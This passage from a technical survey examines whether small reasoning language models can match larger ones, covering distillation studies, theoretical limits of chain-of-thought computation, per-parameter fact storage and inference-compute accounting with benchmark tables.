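The Llama students also did better with short solutions up to 3B and with long ones from 8B. Li and colleagues call this the small model learnability gap. They found a related effect for teacher size, though it disappeared at a smaller student size. A 0.5B student learned more from a 3B teacher than from a 72B one, while a 3B student did about equally well with either.

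Mixing long and short solutions worked better than using either alone. With one long solution for every four short ones, the 3B student averaged 45.9%. Li and colleagues suspect that small models lack the mathematical knowledge to follow an elaborate argument. In support of this, a 1.5B model specialised in mathematics had a much smaller gap than the general model of the same size.

However, 7,500 examples is very little data by current standards. *Through the Valley* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested whether more would help by fine-tuning models on between 8,000 and 220,000 of R1's long solutions. After 8,000 examples, models of every size and family did worse than before fine-tuning. Gemma-3-1B kept only about a quarter of its original accuracy, and even Qwen2.5-14B fell from 50% to 45%.

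With more examples, the models began to recover, and the larger ones did so sooner. The 14B model was well above its starting point after 16,000 examples, and the 1.5B model was slightly above its own after 32,000. Two models were still below their starting points after all 220,000 examples. Qwen2.5-0.5B had gone from 14% to 11% and Gemma-3-1B from 24% to 15%.

Luo and colleagues attribute the early damage to the models' imitation of style. After training on 8,000 examples, the Qwen models reflected on their own work in about 75% of answers, up from under 5%, and at 1.5B and 3B such answers were some 2,000 tokens longer. The models had learned to write "wait" and start again, but not yet to find the mistake. On made-up arithmetic problems, which test only careful calculation, Qwen2.5-7B's answers grew from about 600 to 3,600 tokens while its accuracy dropped by 30%.

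Boizard and colleagues used far more data than the 7,500 problems and found an even lower crossover. On open-ended mathematics, long reasoning beat direct answers for the 1.5B and 3B students with both sets of prompts. Only the 0.5B student did worse with long reasoning, and only with the mathematics prompts. The limit of about 3B was therefore probably due in part to small datasets.

### Do the 2026 models overturn the finding?

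Limite 1B is harder to explain because it is smaller than any student model that clearly benefited in these experiments. Its distillation data contain 5.5 million solutions, about 730 times the number of problems Li and colleagues used. Its score on AIME 2026 rose from 16.9% to 81.7%, though the earlier test limited answers to 8,192 tokens.

Some details of Limite's recipe agree with the 2025 advice. Its teacher, VibeThinker-3B, was also small. The teacher's solutions averaged fewer than 5,000 tokens, and training ended on a subset of longer ones, with a median of about 15,000. Limite also started from a mathematical base model, as VibeThinker-1.5B did. At each position, it learned from the teacher's probabilities for the 32 most likely tokens, which carry more information than the single token the teacher wrote.

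Other details go against the advice. After two rounds of reinforcement learning, Prignano and colleagues fine-tuned Limite on a mixture that included solutions of up to 131,000 tokens, some of them written by a 27B Qwen model. Its score on the February 2025 HMMT rose from 80.6% to 89.7%. The later test allowed answers twice as long, so the new solutions may not account for the whole nine-point gain, but they evidently did no harm. Weibo also favored long solutions, discarding those shorter than 5,000 tokens in its second round of fine-tuning.

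So the 2026 models show that some models of 3B and below can make good use of a stronger model's long reasoning, contrary to the strong version of the claim. A narrower version survives, because a general-purpose small model trained on only a few thousand long solutions will probably get worse. Nobody seems to have trained Limite's base model on an equally large set of short solutions, so we don't yet know whether long ones were the best choice for a 1B model.

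### Is there a floor below one billion parameters?

In 2025, a model seemed to need around a billion parameters to gain much from reasoning training. In *MobileLLM-R1*, the 950-million-parameter model scored 15.5% on AIME 2024 and Qwen3-0.6B scored 11.3%, averaged over 64 runs. Models below 400 million parameters gave no reliable AIME scores. On the easier MATH-500, the three MobileLLM-R1 models scored 74.0% at 950 million parameters, 28.4% at 360 million and 6.2% at 140 million.

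Limite has 1.04 billion parameters, only a tenth more than MobileLLM-R1-950M, the largest MobileLLM-R1 model. On AIME 2025, Limite scores 90.2% and MobileLLM-R1-950M scores 16.3%. The difference in size cannot plausibly account for that gap, so the apparent floor was a limit of the training methods.

The number of worked solutions does not explain the difference either. Meta fine-tuned MobileLLM-R1 with four passes over 6.2 million reasoning examples, about half of them mathematical. The pretraining text differs more. Almost half of Limite's pretraining text consists of problems with solutions, while more than half of MobileLLM-R1's came from a collection of educational web pages. Limite also has 48 layers, compared with MobileLLM-R1's 22, because Prignano and colleagues expected difficult mathematics to need more sequential steps of computation.

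Before any post-training, Limite's base model scored 16.9% on AIME 2026, about the same as the finished MobileLLM-R1-950M scored on the two earlier exams. After distillation, the score was 65 points higher, and later training added another 12. Most of the visible improvement came with distillation and the longer answers it taught, though distillation may have worked so well because of Limite's unusual pretraining.

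Reinforcement learning also had different effects on the two models. Meta found that 100 steps brought no significant improvement to the 950M model after it had learned from a teacher's solutions. Limite's first run, of 213 updates, raised its score on BeyondAIME from 52.3% to 65.3%.

The evidence for a floor is strongest at about half a billion parameters. The 0.5B model that Luo and colleagues trained never recovered from training on long solutions, and the one that Boizard and colleagues trained on mathematics got worse. But both teams used simpler recipes than Limite's, and none of these studies applied one as elaborate to a model below one billion parameters. The genome anchor's 750 million parameters fall in that untested range, but only just, because about 800 million of Limite's parameters are in its layers and nearly all the rest are in tables that represent its vocabulary.

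### Where size still shows

On contest problems, Limite and VibeThinker-3B nearly match some models ten times their size. Prignano and colleagues ran most of the smaller models in their comparison themselves, which removes many differences in test setup. They also repeated Weibo's tests of VibeThinker-3B and got 93.9% on AIME 2026, close to the 94.3% Weibo reported.

ArXivMath, a set of questions from recent research papers, puts the models in a different order.

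| Model | Size | AIME 2026 (%) | HMMT February 2025 (%) | ArXivMath, May 2026 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limite 1B | 1B | 94.0 | 91.4 | 25.1 |
| VibeThinker-3B | 3B | 93.9 | 88.2 | 29.8 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 9B | 90.4 | 83.0 | 31.6 |
| MUSE-Glimmer-30B | 30B | 93.4 | 90.2 | 28.9 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 31B | 89.2 | 86.9 | 35.8 |

Limite has the highest score in both contests, though only narrowly on AIME, and the lowest on the research questions. GLM 5.2, with 753 billion parameters, has a published score of 56.7% on ArXivMath. The order does not follow size exactly, since the 30B MUSE-Glimmer scores below VibeThinker-3B.

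Post-training also improved Limite less on these questions. Its ArXivMath score rose from 20.1% after distillation to 25.1% in the finished model, while its score on the Apex Shortlist, a collection of very hard contest problems, rose from 23.3% to 50.8%. Prignano and colleagues acknowledge that Limite may struggle with knowledge of the mathematical literature. Perhaps a small model can store the methods that recur in contests, but not the much larger stock of facts and definitions used in research. This comparison doesn't prove that, because research questions differ from contest questions in other ways.

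### How far can anyone isolate size?

Comparing finished models from different developers shows very little about the effect of size. *Benchmarking EngGPT2-16B-A3B against Comparable Italian and International Open-source LLMs* (2026) gives AIME 2025 scores for a dozen models under one test setup. Averaged over eight attempts, Qwen3-4B scores 58.3% and Qwen3-8B 61.2%, while Google's Gemma 3 scores 13.3% at 4B and 17.5% at 12B. Llama-3.1-8B and the Italian model Velvet-14B score zero. Doubling or tripling the size within a family raises the score by three or four points, which is less than the score's standard error, while the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models differ by more than forty points. Some of the models tested, such as Llama-3.1-8B, had no training in long reasoning.

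Meta trained its 950M model and two larger models on the same reasoning data, which removes one difference between them. The 950M model scored highest on the MATH test, with 57.8%, compared with 53.0% for a 1.5B OLMo model and 41.4% for a 1.7B SmolLM2. *MobileLLM-R1* attributes this result to better pretraining data.

The cleanest studies use one model family and one training recipe, but pretraining compute still increases with model size. If every model in a family is pretrained on the same amount of text, a 7B model has had 14 times as much pretraining compute as a 0.5B model. An apparent effect of parameter count may therefore be partly an effect of compute, which biological anchors treat as a separate quantity.

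A fixed training recipe also doesn't suit all model sizes equally. Boizard and colleagues tuned the learning rate, the size of each training step, separately for each student model. For training on reasoning, the best rate for the 0.5B student was nearly seven times the best rate for the 14B one. Tan and colleagues used a single rate for reinforcement learning at every size, and Prignano and colleagues used rates 10 to 20 times higher for Limite. The best rates for distillation may differ from those for reinforcement learning, but a rate that works at 72B may well be too low at 0.5B. Measuring the effect of size itself would require tuning the whole recipe separately at each size, which none of these studies does.

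The results for Limite and VibeThinker-3B show that models with one or three billion parameters can achieve at least the scores reported. They don't rule out that a larger model would score higher with equally careful training, and comparisons within model families suggest that it would. Prignano and colleagues ran four tests on both Qwen3.5-4B and Qwen3.5-9B, and the larger model scored four to eight points higher on each.

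## Why can more written steps stand in for more parameters?

Limite 1B matches Kimi K2.5 on AIME 2026 with about a thousandth of the parameters by writing some 30,000 tokens per problem. This works partly because a transformer, the type of neural network behind nearly all current language models, can do only a fixed number of operations one after another before it has to produce a token. Each token it writes lets it do that many more.

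### Depth without new weights

A transformer is a stack of layers, 48 in Limite. For every token, each layer takes numbers from the layer below, mixes in information from earlier tokens through attention, and passes the result up. A chip can process all the tokens of a prompt at once, but it has to run the layers in order. A longer prompt therefore requires more calculation, but not a longer chain of dependent steps.

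Writing a token lengthens the chain of sequential steps. The network chooses the token at the top of the stack, and the token re-enters at the bottom, where all 48 layers can work on it. Attention also gives later tokens access to internal numbers from earlier positions, but those numbers only move up the stack. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes writing as resetting the depth of an intermediate result to zero.

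Doubling Limite's depth by adding 48 layers would take roughly 800 million more parameters. Writing one more token also adds 48 layers of sequential computation, but needs no new parameters.

### Composing a long list of permutations

A permutation of five objects is a reordering of them, such as (2,3,4,5,1). To compose $\sigma$ with $\pi$, go through the entries of $\pi$ and read off the entry of $\sigma$ at each of those positions:

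$$\sigma\circ\pi = (\sigma_{\pi_1},\dots,\sigma_{\pi_5}).$$

Let a = (2,1,3,4,5), b = (2,3,4,5,1) and c = (1,2,3,5,4). Composing a with b gives (1,3,4,5,2), and composing that with c gives (1,3,4,2,5). The order matters, because composing b with a gives (3,2,4,5,1).

A model that writes down each running result needs only the latest one and the next permutation on the list to compute the next result. Five objects have 120 orderings, so a table of 120 × 120 = 14,400 entries covers every possible step, however long the list is.

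A model that answers immediately has to do all the work within its layers. It can save time by combining neighbouring permutations in pairs, then combining the results in pairs, which takes ten rounds for a thousand permutations. But each doubling of the list adds a round, and the number of layers is fixed. *Compositional Reasoning with Transformers, RNNs, and Chain of Thought* (2025) proves that a transformer of fixed depth can solve a related task with written steps, and that one without them can solve it if its depth grows with the logarithm of the input size.

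Some long calculations don't need written steps. To add up a list of numbers and find the remainder after dividing by seven, a network can count how often each number occurs, because the order doesn't matter.

Earlier work showed that transformers that answer immediately can solve only problems in a complexity class called TC⁰, which circuits of fixed depth can solve with a reasonable number of gates. Composing permutations of five objects is among the hardest problems in another class, NC¹, whose circuits may grow deeper as the input gets longer. If NC¹ is larger than TC⁰, no transformer of fixed depth can compose arbitrarily long lists of these permutations in one pass.

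That "if" was widely believed but unproved when Li and colleagues wrote, and such assumptions can fail. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, mentions that OpenAI and Anthropic recently refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, another standard conjecture of the field. But part of the result does not depend on a conjecture. Li and colleagues prove that if a transformer rounds every number to a fixed precision, as real ones do, a single pass can compute only what circuits in a smaller class, AC⁰, can compute. Those circuits provably cannot compose these permutations, or even tell whether a long string has an odd number of ones.

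They also trained three versions of a small transformer from scratch. The first learned to give only the answer. The second also had to predict the running results but never got them back as input. The third wrote the running results and could read them. Only the third version composed permutations well. The other two mostly stayed near 20% accuracy, no better than guessing a number from one to five. Since the second version had seen the same intermediate results in training, the third version's advantage came from reading its own results, not from having more to learn from.

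In another task, repeatedly squaring a number, one layer was enough once the model could write out its steps. Those steps have to contain a result, though. Li and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which a model that wrote only a row of dots before its answer did no better than one that answered immediately.

### How many steps, and with whose program?

The length of the chain of thought determines how much it adds. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) derive this relationship for an input of length $n$ in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*. The limits in the first two rows of the table depend on standard conjectures.

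| Written steps | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰, so it cannot compose arbitrarily long lists of permutations |
| About log n | At most slightly more, and still not whether a route exists through a network of one-way links |
| About n | Anything that a machine with a fixed, finite memory can solve in one reading, including composing permutations |
| About n² | Whether a route exists through a network of one-way links |
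| Any fixed power of n | Exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time |

The positive results come from a construction in which the model simulates one step of a Turing machine, a simple mathematical model of a computer, with each token it writes. The construction idealises attention by assuming that each head spreads its weight evenly over the tokens it selects and ignores the rest. It also slightly changes how the network rescales its internal numbers and lets their precision grow slowly with the length of the text.

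Li and colleagues proved a similar theorem for circuits. With $T$ written steps, a transformer of fixed depth can imitate any circuit of $T$ gates. Each token it writes is the output of one gate. Attention fetches the gate's two inputs, and the rest of the layer computes the output.

The two constructions differ in how they use parameters. The circuit version stores the wiring diagram in the position encoding, a table that marks each position in the text. A larger circuit needs a longer table, so written steps save layers, but storing the circuit still takes up parameters. Merrill and Sabharwal's transformer handles inputs of every length with one set of weights, which is much closer to replacing parameters with steps.

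Both theorems describe what a model could do with some choice of weights. Training may never find those weights, and a real model can make a mistake at any of its thousands of steps. The limits on a single pass concern what happens as inputs grow without bound. Ten rounds of pairing might fit into Limite's 48 layers, so the theory doesn't prove that any particular AIME problem is too hard to answer in a single pass. The theory explains why writing helps, but only experiments can show how many tokens replace how many parameters.

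According to *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), a transformer with no limit on its written steps can simulate any Turing machine. Some Turing machines can run any program given to them as input. So in principle, one transformer of fixed size could carry out any computation if the prompt contained the program and every fact it needed.

### Facts that no reasoning can reach

A 3B model has the same stored facts after reasoning for 64,000 tokens as it had before. For example, it can recall from training or find in a text that the USTC Hackergame, a hacking contest at a Chinese university, began in 2014, but it cannot work out the date by reasoning.

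*Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2024) measured how much factual information a model can store per parameter. Allen-Zhu and Li invented up to 20 million people, gave each a random birth date, birth city, university, field of study and employer, and trained models on their biographies. Because the details were random, they could calculate how many bits a model must have stored to recall them as well as it did. Models trained on each fact 1,000 times stored about 2 bits per parameter, across many sizes and network shapes. Those trained on each fact 100 times stored about 1 bit per parameter.

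Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained GPT-style models of several sizes on random data, which contain no pattern to learn, and found that memorisation levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. A later experiment modelled on theirs, in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026), got only 0.78 bits, so the figure depends heavily on the network and the training.

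| What the model stored | Bits per parameter | Total for 3B parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Random data, Morris and colleagues | 3.6 | 1,350 MB |
| Facts seen 1,000 times | 2 | 750 MB |
| Facts seen 100 times | 1 | 375 MB |
| Random data, later experiment | 0.78 | 290 MB |

(That 750 MB equals the size of the human genome is a coincidence.)

Even by the middle estimates, a 3B model could store 6 billion bits, or 750 MB. That is enough for over 600 million founding years between 1500 and 2025, at about nine bits each, not counting the names they belong to. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that English Wikipedia and all English textbooks together contain less than 14 billion bits of knowledge.

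Real models fall well short of this. They also need parameters for grammar and reasoning, most rare facts appear only a few times in their training text, and much of that text isn't worth remembering. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed seven parts of useless text with one part useful, a model's capacity for useful facts that appeared 100 times in training fell by a factor of 20. Marking the useful text with a special token cut the loss to a factor of two. A small model may therefore lack facts partly because of how it was trained, not only because of its size.

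Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, tested finished models on about 1,300 factual questions, from well-known to very obscure. Among 93 open models, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, each tenfold increase in size added about 16 percentage points to the score. At that rate, a 3B model would score some 37 points below a 671B one. For mixtures of experts, the total number of parameters predicted the score better than the number active per token, as one would expect if facts are spread over all the experts, including those not used for a given token.

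Newer models did not recall noticeably more facts than older ones of the same size. From September 2023 to June 2026, the score at a fixed size rose by 0.13 points a month, with a 95% interval that includes zero. By one estimate, small models' general abilities per parameter double every three and a half months. If factual recall had improved that fast, the score would have risen by about 1.3 points a month.

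However, the test is biased towards size. Li used six models of increasing size to sort the questions by difficulty, and dropped those that a smaller model got right and a larger one got wrong. This makes scores follow size more closely than they otherwise would. In at least some families, newer models also decline to answer more often, which could hide a gain in knowledge over time. Neither problem seems large enough to explain a gap of 37 points.

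In 30 comparisons of a model with and without its reasoning mode, reasoning raised the score by only 2.3 points on average and helped in 18 cases. The benefit was greatest for moderately obscure facts and disappeared for the rarest. Writing out its reasoning may help a model retrieve something it has stored but cannot immediately produce.

### The Compression-Coverage Hypothesis

Xu and colleagues generalize this contrast in what they call the Parametric Compression-Coverage Hypothesis. They argue that reasoning with checkable answers consists of a few reusable operations: searching, applying constraints, catching errors and combining steps. Training can compress these into a small core. Knowledge of the world has no such core, so a model needs enough parameters to cover it piece by piece.

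VibeThinker-3B's own results fit this at first sight. It scores 2.6 points higher than Gemini 3 Pro on AIME 2026 but 21.7 points lower on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry written to be hard even for people who can search the web.

| Model | Size | AIME 2026 (%) | OJBench (%) | GPQA-Diamond (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VibeThinker-3B | 3B | 94.3 | 38.6 | 70.2 |
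| Qwen3.5-4B | 4B | 84.0 | 23.5 | 76.2 |
| Phi4-Reasoning-Plus | 14B | 73.6 | 14.4 | 81.9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 120B | 93.2 | 41.5 | 80.1 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 671B | 94.2 | 48.4 | 82.4 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 1T | 93.3 | 54.7 | 87.6 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | unpublished | 91.7 | 58.8 | 91.9 |

Extra attempts also help less on GPQA-Diamond. The 32-attempt voting procedure removes about half of VibeThinker-3B's errors on AIME 2026 but only 9% of those on GPQA-Diamond, where it raises the score to 72.9%. Missing knowledge would explain this, since a model that lacks a fact will lack it in all 32 attempts. But voting also removes only 18% of the errors on IMO-AnswerBench, which requires little factual knowledge, so the difference may be partly because AIME is easier.

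The smaller models in the table are harder to reconcile with the hypothesis that GPQA-Diamond mainly measures how many facts a model can hold. Microsoft's 14B Phi-4 model scores about as high on the benchmark as DeepSeek V3.2, which has 48 times as many parameters. Qwen3.5-4B scores 76.2%, close to the 106B GLM-4.5-Air's 75.0% and ten points above the 4B Qwen model from seven months earlier. If the hypothesis were right, 4B models should not have improved so quickly.

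The most likely reason is that GPQA-Diamond tests scientific reasoning as well as knowledge. If so, VibeThinker-3B's low score reflects both its parameter count and its training. Weibo started from a programming model and trained it mostly on mathematics and code, and a model of nearly the same size with broader training scores higher. Li's results on obscure facts are a far more direct test of the knowledge half of the hypothesis, and they support it.

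Size still matters for reasoning. When Tan and colleagues used a fixed reinforcement learning recipe, scores rose from 18% at 3B parameters to 54% at 32B. But small models have caught up much faster on reasoning than on factual recall. Between July 2025 and June 2026, the best AIME 2025 score at 3B rose from 36.7% to 91.4%, whereas recall of obscure facts at a given size barely changed over almost three years.

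A 3B model that recalled rare facts as well as a 671B one, without looking them up, would refute the claim about knowledge. The claim about reasoning would be doubtful if small models stopped improving on hard problems that need no outside facts while larger models, trained with equal care, kept improving. The reasoning claim is currently hard to refute because Xu and colleagues do not specify how small the core is or how hard a problem it can handle, and because any small model's failure could be due to insufficient training.

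OJBench may already show a limit to how far written steps can replace parameters. Its programming problems state everything the solver has to know, yet Gemini 3 Pro leads VibeThinker-3B by 20 points, nearly as much as on GPQA-Diamond.

### Why code falls in between

In contest programming, as in contest mathematics, the problem is short and self-contained, and a computer can check the answer. But programmers also rely on known algorithms and data structures, and a model that doesn't remember the right one has to reinvent it. That may partly explain why the gap to Gemini 3 Pro is much wider on OJBench than on LiveCodeBench, where it is seven points.

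Everyday software work requires far more knowledge than contest mathematics does, including which functions a library offers, how they changed between versions, and the conventions of a particular codebase. A model cannot deduce the name someone else chose for a function, but it can look the name up in the files or documentation, then run the program to see whether it works. A model with good tools can therefore get many of these facts from outside its weights.

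### Seven million parameters and a thousand votes

A model can also use the same weights repeatedly without writing text. A looped transformer does this by sending its internal numbers through the same layers several times. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) cites a proof that such a network can perform every deterministic computation that a chain of thought can, in the same number of rounds.

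The Tiny Recursive Model, which Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau introduced in 2025, applies a similar idea with only 7 million parameters, about a 400th of VibeThinker-3B's. It solves grid puzzles such as those in ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows two or three pairs of coloured grids, before and after a transformation, which the solver has to work out and apply to a new grid. The network drafts a solution, then refines its internal state by running the same small module again.

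*Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues, 2025) analyses a public version of the model that scores 40% on 400 of these puzzles. The model reaches that score by attempting 1,000 versions of each puzzle, with different colours or a rotated, mirrored or shifted grid, and taking a majority vote over its answers. With a single attempt per puzzle, it solved 29.25%.

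The refinement added little. With voting, the model scored 38.25% when stopped after the first round and 40.5% after all the rounds. Running the module for longer than in training didn't improve the score further. Training with repeated rounds may still have taught the network to make a better first draft, as Roye-Azar and colleagues acknowledge.

The model also receives an identification number for each puzzle, which it uses to look up a list of learned values in a table. When Roye-Azar and colleagues replaced the numbers with a blank or random one but left the grids unchanged, the model solved none of the 400 puzzles. They suspect that the number retrieves a stored program for that puzzle, which the small network then runs, but they did not check this by examining the network's internals. If they are right, much of what the model has learned is stored in the table, so "7 million parameters"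 understates its size. The model would also need a new table entry before it could attempt a new puzzle.

For comparison, they fine-tuned an 8B Llama model on the same kind of puzzles, and it solved only 2.15%. They deliberately kept that training basic, with no chain of thought, so this result is a poor guide to what 8 billion parameters can do. The tiny model was about 130 times faster per attempt, which made a thousand votes practical.

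## At equal inference compute, does a small model thinking longer beat a larger one?

The 7-million-parameter puzzle solver could use a thousand votes because each attempt took so little compute. Small language models similarly use little compute per token but tend to write many tokens. Limite 1B writes about 30,000 tokens per AIME 2026 problem, while GPT-5.5 writes about 5,000. A small model uses less compute overall only if its savings per token outweigh the extra length.

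### What one answer costs

An answer of $T$ tokens from a model with $N$ active parameters takes about

$$2NT + 2\,n_{\text{layers}}\,n_{\text{heads}}\,d_{\text{head}}\,T^2$$

FLOP, not counting the prompt. The second term is the compute used by attention over the whole answer. Each new token attends to all earlier ones, so doubling the answer's length quadruples this term.

Suppose a 3B model with 36 layers and 16 attention heads of width 128 writes 40,000 tokens. This takes 240 trillion FLOP for its parameters and another 236 trillion for attention. DeepSeek V3.2 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token, which takes 74 billion FLOP. With the same total compute, it could write about 6,400 tokens. If DeepSeek V3.2 needs more tokens than that, the 3B model uses less compute.

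| Tokens from the 3B model | Parameters (trillion FLOP) | Attention (trillion FLOP) | Total (trillion FLOP) | Break-even length with 37B active (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 60 | 15 | 75 | 1,000 |
| 20,000 | 120 | 59 | 179 | 2,400 |
| 40,000 | 240 | 236 | 476 | 6,400 |
| 64,000 | 384 | 604 | 988 | 13,400 |

The last column ignores the larger model's own attention, so the true break-even lengths are somewhat lower. Even so, the 3B model can write more than the larger model for the same compute by a factor that shrinks as its answers grow. It can write ten times as much when its answer is 10,000 tokens long, but only about five times as much at 64,000 tokens.

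A 40,000-token answer from this 3B model takes as much compute as a 5,000-token answer from a model with 48 billion active parameters. OpenAI does not publish GPT-5.5's size, so outsiders can't tell whether it has more or fewer active parameters than that.

### The 2024 result

The claim that a small model can beat a much larger one by computing for longer goes back largely to Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally can be More Effective than Scaling Model Parameters*. They tested a version of Google's PaLM 2 on 500 competition problems from the MATH collection. In one set-up, they trained the model to revise its own answers. In another, they trained a separate scorer to rate each step of a solution, then searched for solutions it rated highly. They compared the results with those of a model with about 14 times as many parameters, which answered once.

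"Equal compute" in this experiment includes pretraining. A model with $M$ times the parameters, trained on the same text, costs $M$ times as much to train and $M$ times as much to run. If the small model may spend the same total, its inference compute can grow by a factor of

$$M + 3\,\frac{D_{\text{pretrain}}}{D_{\text{inference}}}\,(M-1),$$

where $D_{\text{pretrain}}$ is the number of training tokens and $D_{\text{inference}}$ is the number of tokens the model would ordinarily generate over its lifetime. The 3 is there because a training token costs about six FLOP per parameter and a generated token about two.

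Snell and colleagues tried three values of the ratio $R = D_{\text{inference}}/D_{\text{pretrain}}$. The table works out what each one allows when $M = 14$.

| R | Growth in the small model's inference compute | Its inference compute relative to the larger model's |
|---|---|---|
| 0.16 | 258 times | 18 times |
| 0.79 | 63 times | 4.5 times |
| 22 | 16 times | 1.1 times |

The small model generally did better on easy and medium questions or when $R$ was low, and the larger model on the hardest questions or when $R$ was high. Only the last row comes close to equal inference compute, and there the larger model did better on the harder questions. The small model's best results therefore depended on using the compute saved in training for extra inference.

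Some details of the comparison also favored the small model. The larger model got no revisions or search. Snell and colleagues chose the best method for each difficulty level, but the budget left out the 2,048 attempts per question they used to estimate difficulty.

Small models now learn during training to write long chains of thought, so they no longer need a separate scorer. Large models learn this too, so the larger model in the comparison now seldom answers immediately. The 2024 compute accounting also left out attention, which can take half the compute for an answer at current output lengths.

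### Small reasoners against larger ordinary models

Boizard and colleagues found that student models trained on reasoning mostly beat students of the same size trained on direct answers. Many of these results reversed when they accounted for FLOP, because the reasoning models wrote 7 to 15 times as many tokens as direct-answer models of the same size, and their longer training examples took more compute to train on.

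The ordinary models did best on general multiple-choice questions, which test common sense and everyday knowledge. The 7B ordinary model scored 79.1% and the 3B reasoner 75.6%, although the ordinary model took a fifth of the compute to train. Reasoning answers on multiple-choice tasks were 10 to 15 times as long, so if compute per token is proportional to parameter count, the 3B reasoner would also use four to six times as much compute to run. On multiple-choice questions about code, Boizard and colleagues found that a 3B reasoner used ten times as much inference compute as a 7B ordinary model with similar accuracy.

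The results were much closer on open-ended mathematics. A 1.5B reasoner scored almost as well as a 7B ordinary model and took only 1.6 times as much compute to train. The 3B reasoner narrowly beat the 14B ordinary model, but at seven times the length, its answers would take about 1.5 times as much compute to generate. On a code-summarising task, a 7B reasoner matched an ordinary model at equal inference compute, and the reasoner took only 1.3 times as much compute to train.

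Boizard and colleagues conclude that reasoning reaches the Pareto frontier only on open-ended tasks and only from 7B parameters upwards. (A model is on the frontier if no other model is more accurate with less compute.) The 7B threshold may partly reflect which models they trained. A 7B reasoning model that writes seven times as much text uses about as much compute per answer as a 49B non-reasoning model, but the largest model they trained had 14B parameters. The largest reasoning models could therefore be compared at equal compute only with curves fitted to the smaller models.

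The main experiments showed the same pattern when repeated with a different teacher and Google's Gemma 3 students. Two other training methods gave some of the benefit with less compute. Training first on direct answers and then on reasoning for the last quarter of the examples captured most of the gain in accuracy. Shuffling the two kinds of examples together, with reasoning making up about half or less, improved the students' mathematics while their answers stayed short.

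These results apply best to tasks that a model without reasoning training can do reasonably well. On hard contests, a larger model of this kind may not be a real alternative to a small reasoning model. In tests by Prucs and colleagues, Gemma 3 27B solved 26.7% of AIME 2025, while Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507 solved 76.7%. Writing more tokens was clearly a better use of compute there than adding parameters without reasoning training.

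### Reasoners of different sizes

Prucs and colleagues compared 19 open models on five tests of mathematics and science, allowing one attempt per question and including attention in their FLOP estimates. They report that models of 1 to 8 billion parameters often matched models of 30 billion or more while using less compute. But the largest dense model in their results, Gemma 3 27B, is not a reasoning model, so much of the finding is due to the difference in training.

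The fairest comparison in the results is between two Alibaba models of the same generation, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking-2507 and the dense 4B model. The 30B model has three billion active parameters, so it uses about as much compute per token as the 4B model.

| Test | Qwen3-4B-Thinking (%) | Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking (%) |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 76.7 | 83.3 |
| HMMT February 2025 | 56.7 | 73.3 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 63.1 | 71.7 |

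The AIME difference is only two problems on a single run, but Alibaba's own scores also put the 30B model ahead on all three tests. More generally, Prucs and colleagues found that mixtures of experts led the frontier. So extra stored parameters still helped at a given amount of arithmetic, but they require more memory, which a FLOP count does not measure.

The same holds for OpenAI's two open models. GPT-OSS-20B uses 3.6 billion of its 21 billion parameters per token, and GPT-OSS-120B uses 5.1 billion of its 117 billion. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026), a fellowship project at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, finds that the larger model scores higher at every token budget, though each of its tokens takes only 1.4 times the arithmetic. Which model gains more from thinking longer depends on the task. On SciCode, a test of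 scientific programming, the larger model gained about five times as much as the smaller one from the same proportional increase in tokens, but on tau2-bench, a test of tool use, the smaller model gained more.

GPT-OSS-120B is also the model whose contest scores are closest to VibeThinker-3B's. VibeThinker-3B has a 39th of the parameters, but, not counting attention, it uses less compute per answer only if it writes less than 1.7 times as many tokens as GPT-OSS-120B.

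### When reading memory costs more than arithmetic

To produce a token, a chip also has to spend time reading from memory the model's parameters and the key-value cache, which holds the data attention uses from every earlier token. A data centre that serves thousands of requests together can read the parameters once and use them for the next token of every request. Each request has its own cache, though, so the time spent reading caches grows with the number of requests.

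Sadhukhan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Kinetics*, add this cost to the usual FLOP count:

$$\text{eFLOPs} = C_{\text{comp}} + I \cdot C_{\text{mem}}.$$

$C_{\text{comp}}$ is the amount of arithmetic, $C_{\text{mem}}$ is the amount of memory read, and $I$ is the amount of arithmetic a chip can do in the time it takes to read one unit of memory, which is large on modern chips. They estimate that, once answers pass about 4,000 tokens, attention uses 10 to 1,000 times as many resources as the parameters.

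This puts small models at a disadvantage because their caches are large for their size. Qwen3-0.6B takes up 1.2 GB, but its cache for 32,000 tokens takes up 3.5 GB. Qwen3-32B has 53 times as many parameters, but its cache for the same number of tokens takes up only 8 GB.

The effect on the break-even length can be large. If only parameter arithmetic counted, a 32,000-token answer from the 0.6B model would use as much compute as 600 tokens from the 32B model. If only cache reads counted, it would use as much as about 21,000 tokens, because total reads grow with the square of the length and the 32B model's cache is only 2.3 times as big. For a less extreme pair, Sadhukhan and colleagues calculate that 8,000 tokens from a 14B model use as much compute as 24,000 from a 4B model under the old accounting, but only as much as 9,000 under theirs.

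They then tested Qwen3 models from 0.6B to 32B on AIME 2024. Below about 14B, moving to a larger model raised accuracy more than spending the same resources on longer answers or more attempts. The 14B model beat the 4B and 8B models even at budgets where its own accuracy was below 40%. For DeepSeek's distilled Qwen models, the threshold was about 7B.

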